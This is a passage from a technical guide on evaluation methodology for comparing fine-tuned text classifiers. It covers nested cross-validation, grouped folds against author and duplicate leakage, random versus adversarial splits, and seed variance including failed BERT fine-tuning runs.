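The run in step 4 has no inner fold left for deciding when to stop training, so it needs the same kind of stopping rule as a final model trained on all the documents.

The search may select different configurations in different outer folds. This is not a fault, because the nested score describes the whole learning procedure, including the search, rather than any one learning rate. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the search once more on all 600 documents.

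Nested cross-validation brought Varma and Simon's error estimates close to the true error. On data with a signal, the support vector machine's nested error averaged 35.3% and its true error 32.0%. On data without a signal, the first classifier had a nested error of 54.2%, slightly worse than chance. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but an extra sample can't reduce the error when the data contain no signal. A more likely cause is that they used leave-one-out in the outer loop, so the held-out sample's class was outnumbered 20 to 19 in the training data.

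The drawback is the number of runs. Baygin and colleagues give it as *K*ₒ(*K*ᵢ × *c* + 1), with *K*ₒ outer folds, *K*ᵢ inner folds and *c* configurations. The invented study, with 12 configurations per model, would need the following:

| Method | Runs per model | Runs for two models | Selection bias in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed in advance | 5 | 10 | no |
| Best of 12 by mean score on the test folds | 60 | 120 | yes |
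| Best of 12 on one inner validation part per fold | 60 | 120 | no |
| Nested, three inner folds | 185 | 370 | no |
| Nested, five inner folds | 305 | 610 | no |

At five minutes a run, the last row takes about 51 hours and the first takes 50 minutes.

### Is nesting worth its cost?

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, justified the extra computation of tuning inside each fold by showing that tuning can overfit in the same way as training. In one experiment, they generated a thousand datasets of 64 samples and used a program to adjust a classifier's settings step by step to lower its cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose as the program fitted the settings to chance features of the sample. The later steps therefore made the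 classifier worse as well as making its error estimate less accurate.

In Cawley and Talbot's experiments, the effects of overfitted tuning were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They therefore recommend comparing combinations of an algorithm and a tuning method, and repeating the tuning for every new sample of data, which in cross-validation means every training set.

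Wainer and Cawley later tested whether the extra runs in nested cross-validation change any decisions. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018; journal version 2021) compares it with "flat" cross-validation, which uses the same folds to tune each algorithm and to rank the tuned algorithms. For each of 115 two-class datasets, they used half the data to pick an algorithm with each method and the other half to measure the pick's accuracy. They repeated this six times per dataset.

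The two methods picked the same algorithm in 71% of cases when the candidates were the three strongest algorithms, and in 62% when they were all 12. On datasets with at least 2,000 rows, agreement rose to 80% and 71%. Where the methods disagreed, the difference in accuracy was on average smaller than the error of the nested estimate itself, which Wainer and Cawley took as their threshold for practical relevance. Always using a random forest lowered accuracy by a relevant amount, so comparing algorithms was useful even though nesting added little.

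These results do not justify a flat comparison in a language model paper. Wainer and Cawley limit their advice to practitioners who need a good classifier for one problem, and exclude scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. Flat scores can change which algorithm ranks first. In their study, gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, came first by flat scores but third by nested scores. It had one more setting to tune than the two algorithms that then ranked above it, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that this inflated its flat scores. Their algorithms had at most three settings, none of their datasets were for text classification, and they are less confident about deep networks. Their threshold is also too lenient for comparing models in a paper, because a difference within the error of the estimate may not matter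 to a user but may account for all of a published improvement.

The two papers therefore disagree less than the later title suggests. A company that wants a working classifier can tune and choose on the same folds, as long as it doesn't treat the winning score as a reliable estimate of performance. But a researcher who publishes the scores as evidence about the models has to compute them on data that wasn't used for tuning.

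### Cheaper ways to keep the score clean

Fixing all settings before the first run, for instance at the values each model's developers recommend, takes the least computation. Baygin and colleagues note that nested cross-validation adds little when a researcher has specified everything beforehand. But the fixed values may suit one model better than the other. The comparison then holds only for those settings, and a reader who tunes both models may find that they rank differently.

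If tuning seems necessary, holding out one validation part from each fold's training data is usually the best compromise. The researcher trains all 12 configurations on the same 408 documents, compares them on the 72 validation documents, and uses only the best one to label the test fold. This takes 60 runs per model, as many as the flat method, and removes the selection bias. There is therefore little reason to tune on the test folds when a model needs a validation part for early stopping anyway.

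An accuracy measured on 72 documents has a standard error of 4.7 points, so luck will often decide between two good configurations. A poor choice makes the model slightly worse, and the score on the test fold will include that loss. Averaging the validation scores over all five folds and using one configuration everywhere would make the choice more stable, but it would let some of the bias back in, because the validation documents in one fold are test documents in another.

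Both models should also get the same tuning budget, with the same number of configurations and comparable ranges of values. Suppose the noise in a configuration's mean score has a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher tries ten configurations of Model A on the test folds and only one of Model B, Model A gains 1.5 points on average from noise alone. Nesting would remove this bias, but Model A would still be better tuned, so the comparison would partly reflect the difference in tuning effort. Equal budgets can still leave a flat comparison biased. If the noise is 1 point for one model and 2 points for the other, trying ten configurations of each adds an average of 1.5 points to the first model's score and 3.1 to the second's.

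### When the partition decides the setting

A search that never uses the test fold can still choose a different setting when the tuning data are partitioned differently. Moss, Leslie and Rayson (2018), in *Using J-K-fold Cross Validation to Reduce Variance When Tuning NLP Models*, used 1,000 film reviews to tune a random forest that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They chose one setting, the share of features the forest considers at a time, by five-fold cross-validation, and repeated the search on 1,000 different partitions of the same reviews. The chosen value ranged from 0.03 to 0.4, almost the whole range searched. The tuned models' accuracy on 49,000 held-out reviews ranged from 71% to 73.5%, so the tuning partition could have raised or lowered the forest's score by two points in a comparison with another model.

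Their remedy is to average each setting's score over several partitions before choosing a setting. With ten partitions instead of one, the standard deviation of the chosen value fell by about half, and the accuracy of the worst tuned model rose from 71.3% to 72.1%. They also found that, for a fixed number of runs, few folds and many partitions worked better. With 20 runs per setting, four partitions into five folds gave a steadier estimate of the tuned model's accuracy than two partitions into ten folds or one into twenty.

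An unstable choice of settings does not always reduce accuracy. When Moss and colleagues tuned a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, different partitions led to settings of 10, 50 or 100, yet the worst of the tuned models was only 0.05 points less accurate than the best possible one. They also tuned the width of an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, on 6,248 tweets. With a single ten-fold cross-validation, the selected width varied almost at random between 30 and 90, whereas with eight partitions into five folds it was usually 70. The tuned network's estimated accuracy was fairly stable in both cases, which suggests that the width had little effect on quality.

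Moss and colleagues did not test transformers, and their remedy takes a lot of compute for these models. Tuning one model over 12 configurations with ten partitions into five folds would take 600 runs, and nesting the search inside five outer folds would take about 3,000. Researchers fine-tuning language models will usually do better to try fewer configurations, such as three or four well-separated learning rates, and to use extra partitions only to compare the best two. If the ranking of these two still changes between partitions, either is acceptable, as long as the researcher chooses without looking at the test fold.

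## Drawing folds when texts share authors, sources or wording

A researcher can make every decision without using the test fold and still publish an inflated score if test texts share authors, sources or wording with training texts. Random partitioning assumes that texts are independent, meaning that one text gives no more information about another than any text from the same population would. Annotated corpora often violate this assumption because they contain many sentences from one document, posts by one author, notes about one patient or answers to one prompt, and some texts are near-copies of others.

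### Recognising the author instead of reading the text

Suppose the 600 documents in the invented study came from 30 authors, with 20 documents each, and carried two equally common labels. Half the authors have 16 documents labelled "positive", and the other half have 4. A model could ignore the content and recognise each author by spelling, favourite phrases or a signature. With random folds, it trains on about 16 documents by each author, learns the author's usual label, and gives that label to the rest, which makes its accuracy 80%. If each author's documents all stay in one fold, every test author is new to the model and its accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than guessing.

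Real models use both kinds of evidence, in different proportions. If Model A got 30 of its 486 correct labels by recognising authors, and Model B got only 6 of its 474 that way, keeping each author's texts in the same fold would leave A with 456 and B with 468, putting B two points ahead.

Recognising authors is a legitimate advantage if the 30 people who wrote the dataset will also write the texts that the model labels later. Baygin and colleagues therefore choose the folds to match the intended use. Whatever will be new when the model is used, whether a document, an author or a hospital, should also be new in the test fold.

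### Measured effects on text

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding names in a text and labelling each as a person, place or other type. In *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains when names in the test set also occur in the training set. For each of five datasets, they kept the test set fixed and built 55 training sets of equal size, in which between 0% and 100% of the texts shared a name with the test set. They trained three models on each training set, 825 in all. The gap between F1 on all names and F1 on names absent from training grew with the overlap (correlation 0.57). F1 on the absent names rose only weakly (correlation 0.18), so the overlap mainly helped with names that were in the training set.

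They also trained the models on the full original training sets. F1 was between 1.6 and 14.9 points lower on unseen names than on all names. The largest drops came from a dataset of *New York Times* articles:

| Model | F1, all names | F1, unseen names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNER | 95.0 | 87.4 | 7.7 |
| ITER | 94.5 | 82.1 | 12.4 |
| ASP | 94.4 | 79.5 | 14.9 |

The three models are within 0.7 points of each other on the usual score but almost eight points apart on unseen names. Part of each drop may occur because unseen names are rarer and harder anyway, but that would not explain why one model loses twice as much as another on the same names.

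The effect can be even larger on a small dataset. Wesley (2026), in *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers*, classified 307 person-place pairs from 35 English documents by whether the text implies that the person was ever at the place (true, probable or false). The score is macro recall, the average of the recall for each class, and guessing gives 0.33.

| Classifier | Pairs divided at random | Documents kept together |
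|---|---|---|
| ExtraTrees (randomised decision trees) | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Random forest | 0.709 | 0.372 |
| Logistic regression | 0.542 | 0.395 |

Grouping by document reverses the ranking. The grouped scores are too close to chance to show that logistic regression is best, but they do show that the tree methods' lead came from having text from the same documents in both the training and test sets. Wesley attributes the inflated scores to people and places that recur across documents. Those still appear in both sets after grouping by document, so material shared within a document is the likelier cause. None of these classifiers is a transformer, and a language model might gain more or less from shared documents.

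*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared two ways of detecting false answers from a language model to questions about scientists. When questions about the same scientist could appear in both the training and test data, the methods had AUCs of 0.917 and 0.904. When each scientist's questions were kept in the same fold, the AUCs were 0.908 and 0.765. The second pair came from cross-validation and the first from a single test set, which may account for some of the change.

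### How to draw grouped folds

Grouped folds keep all texts that share an author, document or other source on the same side of every split.

1. Decide what will be new when someone uses the model.
2. Give every text an identifier for that unit, such as its author.
3. Find near-duplicates and merge their groups. If one author's text nearly copies another's, all texts by both authors form one group.
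4. Sort the groups from largest to smallest. Place each in the fold where it leaves the fold sizes and class shares most even.
5. Check that no identifier occurs in two folds, and count the groups and classes in each.
6. Draw the inner validation part by whole groups too.

In the Python library scikit-learn, GroupKFold keeps each group in a single fold, and StratifiedGroupKFold also balances the classes across folds as far as the groups allow. If one author wrote 12 of the 15 documents in a rare class, one fold must contain at least those 12. The researcher can then use fewer folds and pool the predictions before calculating F1, but the score for that class will still depend largely on that author's documents.

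Step 6 matters because a model can score well on a randomly drawn validation part by recognizing authors. The researcher may then choose a checkpoint that does well on authors seen in training and badly on new ones. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship in Romanian texts, applies the same grouping to tuning and assigns whole works to splits before cutting them into chunks.

Researchers need to record author identifiers when they collect the texts. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (Utsa, 2026) divided 286,994 Reddit posts by author, but the control posts, half of the total, lacked consistent user identifiers. Only the posts about anxiety are therefore certain to be separated by author.

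Sometimes the merging in step 3 joins nearly all the texts into one group, as with news articles that share names. Babl and colleagues instead treated documents as points in a network, linked according to how many names they share. They then used a minimum-cut algorithm to divide the network into training, development and test sets of chosen sizes while cutting as few links as possible. This removed all overlap between the sets in at least four of their seven datasets and reduced it in the others.

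### Finding near-duplicates

A program can find exact copies after it has removed capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. For near-copies, a common method is to list every sequence of five consecutive words in each text and compare the lists. With *A* and *B* as the sets of sequences from two texts, the two usual measures are

$$\text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{containment of } A \text{ in } B = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

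If a short text has 20 sequences and all of them occur in a longer text with 100, the Jaccard similarity is 0.2 but the containment is 1. Containment is therefore the better measure when texts differ in length. For 600 texts, a program can compare all 179,700 pairs directly. Larger collections require MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from short fingerprints of the texts.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918. After removing documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more, it still found that 51 of 2,944 held-out documents had at least 90% of their five-word sequences in the training data. Many were the same newspaper issue under two library numbers, with a similarity of about 0.75, just below the cutoff. The paper then moved every held-out document with at least 50% of its sequences in the training data to the training side. In cross-validation,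 the researcher would group such texts so that they stay in the same fold. *KinyaMed* (2026) uses a program to assemble its corpus from hand-written phrases. It groups each phrase with any longer phrase that contains it, an overlap that a search for exact copies would miss.

Checking for shared wording misses some connections between texts. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, examined 262,276 Reddit records, of which 113,081 were altered copies made to enlarge the dataset. In a random split, MinHash flagged 29.1% of the test records as near-duplicates of training records. Tracing each copy to its original linked 50.2% of the test records to the training set. Of the test records that MinHash did not flag, 30.0% had such a link. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the data first, then making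 altered copies only from each split's training texts. Boulila and colleagues could not check for shared authors or threads.

*Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) offers a simple measure of the overlap that remains between training and test texts. It finds the most similar training text for each test text and averages the similarity scores. Reading the twenty closest pairs is also worth the few minutes it takes.

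Duplicates distort comparisons because some models gain more from them than others. Roth copied test rows into the training data of tabular datasets and found that single decision trees gained most and naive Bayes gained least. Naive Bayes is a simple method based on word or feature frequencies.

### What 600 sentences from 30 documents are worth

Grouped folds remove the inflation, but results from related texts still contain less information than the same number of independent results. Suppose the researcher had labelled 600 sentences, 20 from each of 30 documents. If the model performs poorly on a document's style or subject, it will probably get several of that document's sentences wrong.

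Let ρ be the correlation between the model's results (right or wrong) on two sentences from the same document, σ² the variance of a single result, and *m* the number of sentences per document. The variance of a document's total is the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. The variance of the accuracy over all *n* sentences is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

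The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sentences that would give the same precision. At 80% accuracy, σ² is 0.16.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 1.6 points |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 308 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 207 | 2.8 points |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 125 | 3.6 points |
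| 0.5 | 10.5 | 57 | 5.3 points |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 7.3 points |

Baygin and colleagues count 600 short brain-wave recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units for any claim about new people. For precision, 30 is the worst case, shown in the last row, but even a correlation of 0.1 between recordings from the same person reduces the effective sample size by about two thirds.

Uneven group sizes reduce the effective sample size further. The formula still holds if *m* is replaced by the sum of the squared group sizes divided by *n*. If ten documents supplied 40 sentences each and twenty supplied 10 each, that value would be 30, and the effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 would fall from 207 to 154. When two models are compared, ρ applies to the difference between their results on each sentence. It may be lower than for either model alone, because a confusing document tends to lower both models'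 scores.

When the groups are the same size, the researcher can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ, by computing the accuracy in each of the 30 documents and dividing the standard deviation of these accuracies by √30. A standard deviation of 15.2 points gives a standard error of 2.8 points.

### The dispute over random splits

Two papers with almost the same title reach different conclusions about whether random splits are good enough. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) re-ran six part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. Researchers had long compared such taggers on one fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* articles. On that split, the Stanford tagger beat the LAPOS tagger by 97.35% to 97.22%, a statistically significant difference. On twenty random splits, Stanford's lead was significant on only one, and LAPOS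 was ahead on two. On a re-annotated version of the articles, LAPOS was ahead on fourteen splits. Most other pairs of taggers next to each other in the ranking kept their order. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that researchers should compare systems on several random splits.

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared scores from random splits with scores on newly drawn samples, such as later headlines or text from another news agency. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven language tasks tested. In one task, a classifier using BERT had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on books from another collection.

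They also tried adversarial splits, which make the test set as different from the training set as possible. These splits came closer to the new-sample scores on average but still overestimated performance on four tasks, and they underestimated it on emoji prediction, where the result was worse than guessing.

Gorman and Bedrick are right that the ranking on a single split can be luck, and that testing on several splits reveals this. But averaging over random splits makes a score steadier without making it apply to new material, as Søgaard and colleagues rightly argue. Gorman and Bedrick noticed a sign of this when accuracy was slightly higher on their random splits, which they attributed to shuffling sentences instead of documents. On the fixed split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and once in the test set, whereas shuffling would tend to scatter those fifteen sentences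 across the training and test sets.

The adversarial remedy is less convincing than the criticism. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a library with 31 ways of dividing a dataset and tests ten of them with simple classifiers on five text classification datasets. On sentences from film reviews, one adversarial method lowered macro recall by 29.1 points compared with a random split, and another didn't lower it at all. The second method separated short sentences from long ones, and the classifier was about equally accurate on both. An adversarial score is useful as a stress test, but it depends too heavily on the splitting method to estimate performance on any particular population.

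### New texts from known sources, or new sources

It is easier to decide how to draw the folds once the researcher specifies which texts the model will have to label. A hospital that will use a model on its own doctors' future notes needs a score for new notes by doctors in the training data. Each doctor's notes should then appear in both training and test folds, with near-duplicates kept in the same fold. If writing habits or subjects change over time, training on earlier notes and testing on later ones is more realistic. A hospital that wants to adopt someone else's model needs a score for hospitals outside the training data, so all the notes from any one hospital should be in the same fold.

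Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, compared such splits on government purchase records. The task was to assign a product code to a short description. These are the accuracies for Amazon purchases by Washington State agencies:

| Split | Nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.5% | 87.1% |
| New descriptions | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Later purchases | 81.3% | 84.9% |
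| New suppliers | 83.5% | 85.8% |

The nearest-neighbour method copies the code of the most similar training description. It does well on the random split because 61.2% of the test descriptions also occur in the full training portion. On the other splits, DistilBERT leads by 2.3 to 3.6 points. Gupta trained it once per split, so the exact margins could change with another seed. Gupta sells a product for this task, but these results come from public data.

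New suppliers were easier than new descriptions here because different suppliers sell the same products, so 41.9% of the test descriptions still had a match in training. The order was reversed on California's records, where DistilBERT scored 40.4% on new descriptions and 32.6% on new suppliers, so one score cannot be used in place of the other.

The ranking of two models can also change when the test text comes from a new source. Søgaard and colleagues tested a part-of-speech tagger with and without a final layer that chooses all the tags in a sentence jointly. They scored each version by the share of errors it avoided relative to guessing. On random splits of *Wall Street Journal* text, the tagger scored 0.962 with the layer and 0.952 without it. On text from the Xinhua news agency, it scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it. The second difference is small, though they report it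 as significant.

How much a score drops on text from a new source depends on both the model and the source. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) took more than 20 models trained on an old news dataset and tested them on modern text. They found no evidence of a decline for RoBERTa and T5, but results varied widely among the other models. In *How different is different?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on a broad mixture of texts lost 63 F1 points on e-mails.

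If a dataset has only five sources, leaving out one at a time gives five scores, and one unusual source can determine the result of the comparison. If it has only one source, no split can measure performance on others. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets, and even a small labelled sample from a second source would reveal a drop like the one on e-mails. When there are enough sources and the future use is uncertain, the researcher can run both kinds of folds, which would take 20 runs instead of 10 in the invented study. If A led on known authors and B on new ones, both results would belong in the table.

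## Variation from the training seed

If the researcher in the invented study repeated all ten runs with new seeds but the same documents, saved folds and settings, the counts of correct labels would change. This variation is often about a point when every run succeeds, but it can exceed ten points when some runs fail. In that case, the mean may be far from every run's score.

### What the seed controls

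In most programs, one seed fixes all the random elements of training: the initial weights of the new layer (or of the matrices that LoRA inserts), the order of the texts and hence the make-up of each batch, and dropout. A researcher can separate their effects by giving each element its own seed.

The seed does not control the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers. A GPU does many additions in parallel, so their order can change from run to run. Because computers round the result of every addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Researchers can switch to deterministic versions of such operations, which are about 15% slower, but no seed will reproduce a particular run of the fast versions.

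Rounding differences can change results as much as a new seed. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, fine-tuned a model with 1.4 billion weights on common-sense questions, without deterministic operations. The standard deviation was 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds and 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 0.12 to 1.5 points), but larger experiments support the same conclusion.

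### How small differences grow

Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for the order of the images, 0.23 for random alterations of the images and 0.22 for GPU arithmetic. If these effects were independent, they would combine to give a standard deviation of 0.47 points, but varying all the sources at once gave only 0.26.

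To explain this, they changed one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and trained the network again. Its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.2 points after one epoch, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. Both networks ended at about 90%, but when the researchers repeated the experiment with other weights, the final scores varied nearly as much as they did with all sources of randomness combined. Any difference, however small, can change the course of training, and a second difference adds little further variation. A small language model behaved the same way.

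Differences grow because each update starts from the weights that earlier updates left behind. In fine-tuning, the new layer has a large influence on the first updates. Let *h* be the pretrained network's numerical summary of a text, *W* the weights of the new layer, *p* the predicted class probabilities, and *y* a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With the usual training loss *L*, cross-entropy, the signal that reaches the pretrained layers is

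$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(p - y)$$

Since *W* starts out random, the first changes to the pretrained weights point in a partly random direction.

Pretraining reduces the effect. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied each network during training, changed the copy slightly, and trained both versions the same way. In networks trained from random weights, changing one weight early on was enough to make the two versions reach different solutions. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, but their stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

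The seed matters most with small datasets, partly because they allow so few updates. With batches of 16, the 408 training documents of the invented study give 26 steps per epoch, or 78 in three epochs. Three epochs on 67,000 texts take about 12,600 steps, so training has far longer to recover from a bad start. A small training set also constrains the model less, so two fitted models can make the same predictions on all 408 documents and still differ on many new ones.

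### The failed BERT runs

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) showed how much the seed could affect results. They fine-tuned BERT-large, an encoder with 340 million weights, 2,100 times across four tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests, changing only the seeds within each task. On each of the three smaller datasets they combined 25 seeds for the initial weights with 25 for the data order, and on the largest they combined 15 with 15. The table gives standard deviations in points (for CoLA, hundredths of a correlation coefficient).

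| Task | Training examples | Both vary | Only data order varies | Only initial weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Again, fixing one source made little difference, even though the new layer holds only 0.0006% of the weights. Much of the variation on the three smaller datasets came from failed runs. On MRPC and RTE, the scores formed two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one near the score from always guessing the most common label.

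Researchers at the time mostly blamed failed runs on small datasets or on "catastrophic forgetting", in which fine-tuning destroys what the model learned in pretraining. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds. When they trained for the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. Training for as many steps as on the full data left no failed runs on two of the datasets and only one on the third, so the small datasets had caused failures by shortening the training.

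The failed runs had lost some of their language ability, but this forgetting turned out to be a by-product of failed training. They had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a model that gives two classes equal probability. The gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished, so most of the network barely changed.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, traced most failures to the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which the original method corrects. BERT's developers had left this correction out. Without it, the update at step *t* is too large by the factor

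$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{t}}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^{t}}}$$

Without the correction, the first update is 3.2 times its corrected size. The ratio peaks at 6.6 around step 12, is still 3.6 at step 78, and falls to 1.01 only after about 4,000 steps. A three-epoch run on 408 documents would therefore make updates at least three times too large throughout, whereas in a long run the problem affects only the early updates. Without the correction, 48% of Zhang and colleagues' 50 runs on RTE scored below 55%, which is close to guessing.

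They then kept the corrected optimiser and tried two further changes, training for longer and replacing the top pretrained layers with random weights. These are mean test scores and standard deviations over 20 seeds:

| Dataset | Three epochs | Longer training | Top layers re-initialised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 73.1 ± 1.3 |
| MNLI, cut to 1,000 examples | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
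| CoLA | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 62.4 ± 1.7 | 63.9 ± 1.9 | 61.9 ± 2.3 |

The gains on the reduced MNLI dataset are very large, but neither change made the scores vary less on CoLA. Mosbach and colleagues arrived at a similar recipe of 20 epochs, a small learning rate and the corrected optimiser, which cut the standard deviation over seeds on MRPC from 3.9 points to 0.8.

The correction is now the easiest of these fixes to apply. According to Zhang and colleagues, the widely used Transformers library made it the default in July 2019, before either paper appeared, though many studies continued to use the uncorrected version. Researchers still have to set up longer training and layer re-initialisation themselves, and for re-initialisation they also have to decide how many layers to replace.

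Early stopping can undo the benefit of a longer schedule. In a successful run that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the gradients stayed small until about step 70. On 408 documents that is almost three epochs, so a rule that stops after two epochs without improvement could end such a run just before the model starts to learn. Applying the rule only after a minimum number of steps, such as 200, would prevent this.

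### Scores with two peaks

A single failed run can reverse a comparison. Suppose the documents in the invented study belong to two equally common classes, and Model A's run on fold 3 fails and scores 50%. Model A then has 453 correct labels instead of 486, and its accuracy is 75.5%, 3.5 points below Model B's. If one run in ten fails, the chance of at least one failure in five runs is 41%.

Failures also make the mean and standard deviation hard to interpret. If a share *q* of runs fails with score *f* and the others all score *s*, then

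$$\text{mean} = qf + (1-q)s, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = (s-f)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The standard deviation is largest when half the runs fail, and it shrinks as more of them fail. With the old BERT recipe, Mosbach and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 4.5 points on RTE. The mean was 50.9%, below the 53% from always guessing the more common label, so the scores were fairly steady because most runs had learned nothing.

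Failures are still common in recent work. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained five transformers and four older classifiers with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks. BERT's accuracy on sentiment in financial news had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across seeds, compared with 0.5 points when they resampled the test set for a single fitted BERT. The results of support vector machines and logistic regression did not vary with the seed. The standard deviation of F1 was above 0.075 in eight of the eleven combinations of transformer and task (nine according to the abstract).

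Their results for BART, an encoder-decoder transformer, on yes-or-no questions look like a mixture of successful and failed runs. About 60% of the answers are "yes". The second row below shows what the results would be if half the runs always answered "yes" and the other half scored 0.80 on every measure.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Zobel's 100 runs | 0.70 ± 0.11 | 0.57 ± 0.25 | 0.65 ± 0.15 | 0.59 ± 0.21 |
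| Half failed, half at 0.80 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.55 ± 0.25 | 0.65 ± 0.15 | 0.59 ± 0.21 |

Other mixtures could produce similar figures, but this one closely matches all four measures. If it is right, hardly any run had an accuracy near the mean of 70%. Giving the number of failed runs and the average of the rest alongside the overall mean would tell readers more.

Yuan and Zobel conclude that the scores of such models are "effectively unknown". That is fair for a published score from one unchecked run. But a glance at the training loss or the validation score exposes most failures, and a user who retrains after one would get steadier results. Yuan and Zobel also chose not to tune each model, so their figures describe untuned training. (They give one learning rate as 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03, which is presumably a misprint for 2 × 10⁻⁵.)

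Training runs can also fail on larger datasets. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, fine-tuned RoBERTa with ten seeds on each of four datasets of 3,882 to 14,003 arguments. The standard deviation of F1 ranged from 0.126 to 0.213. On one dataset, UKP, RoBERTa averaged 69.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 13.9 points, while a logistic regression on 55 hand-built features reached 77.5%. Three runs at 50% and seven at 78% would give almost the same mean and standard deviation as RoBERTa's. If that is what happened, a typical successful run did about as well as the simpler model, and the failed runs caused the eight-point gap in the means.

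On a dataset of Reddit debates, their RoBERTa runs varied little in accuracy (51.0% ± 2.2) but greatly in recall (59.0% ± 25.6). When accuracy is near chance, the seed mainly affects how often the model answers "persuasive". With balanced classes, a model that always gives that answer has an F1 of 0.67 for that class, and one that never gives it has an F1 of 0. Neither model has learned to distinguish the classes, so researchers should check the predictions or accuracy, as well as F1, for failed runs.

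*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025) covers twelve tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, with ten seeds each. An earlier version under the same title (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) used five seeds. Both versions label the variation over seeds "VAR", but the formula contains a square root, so the figures are standard deviations. For RoBERTa-large, they range from 0.06 points on a large dataset of question pairs to 16.8 on COPA, a small test of cause and effect.

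RTE is part of both collections, but its results differ greatly between them. RoBERTa averaged 85.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the GLUE experiments, and 72.9% with a standard deviation of 16.7 points in the SuperGLUE experiments. The larger deviation is about what four failures in ten runs would produce. The task is the same, so the cause is probably the training settings or the input format. Seed variance therefore depends on the whole learning procedure, and a researcher can't look it up for a model or a dataset alone.

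Bui and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with three billion weights. Its results varied less than RoBERTa's on ten of the twelve tasks. They suggest that LoRA helps because it updates few weights, but the two models also differ in size and design, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

### Seed variance when every run succeeds

Two successful runs can have nearly equal scores and still label many texts differently. On MRPC, Bui and colleagues' RoBERTa runs had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, yet any two of them disagreed on 7.1% of the test items on average. With two classes, one run is right and the other wrong wherever they disagree. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run, independently of the others, then a run's score on *m* test texts has a standard deviation of

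$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{2m}}$$

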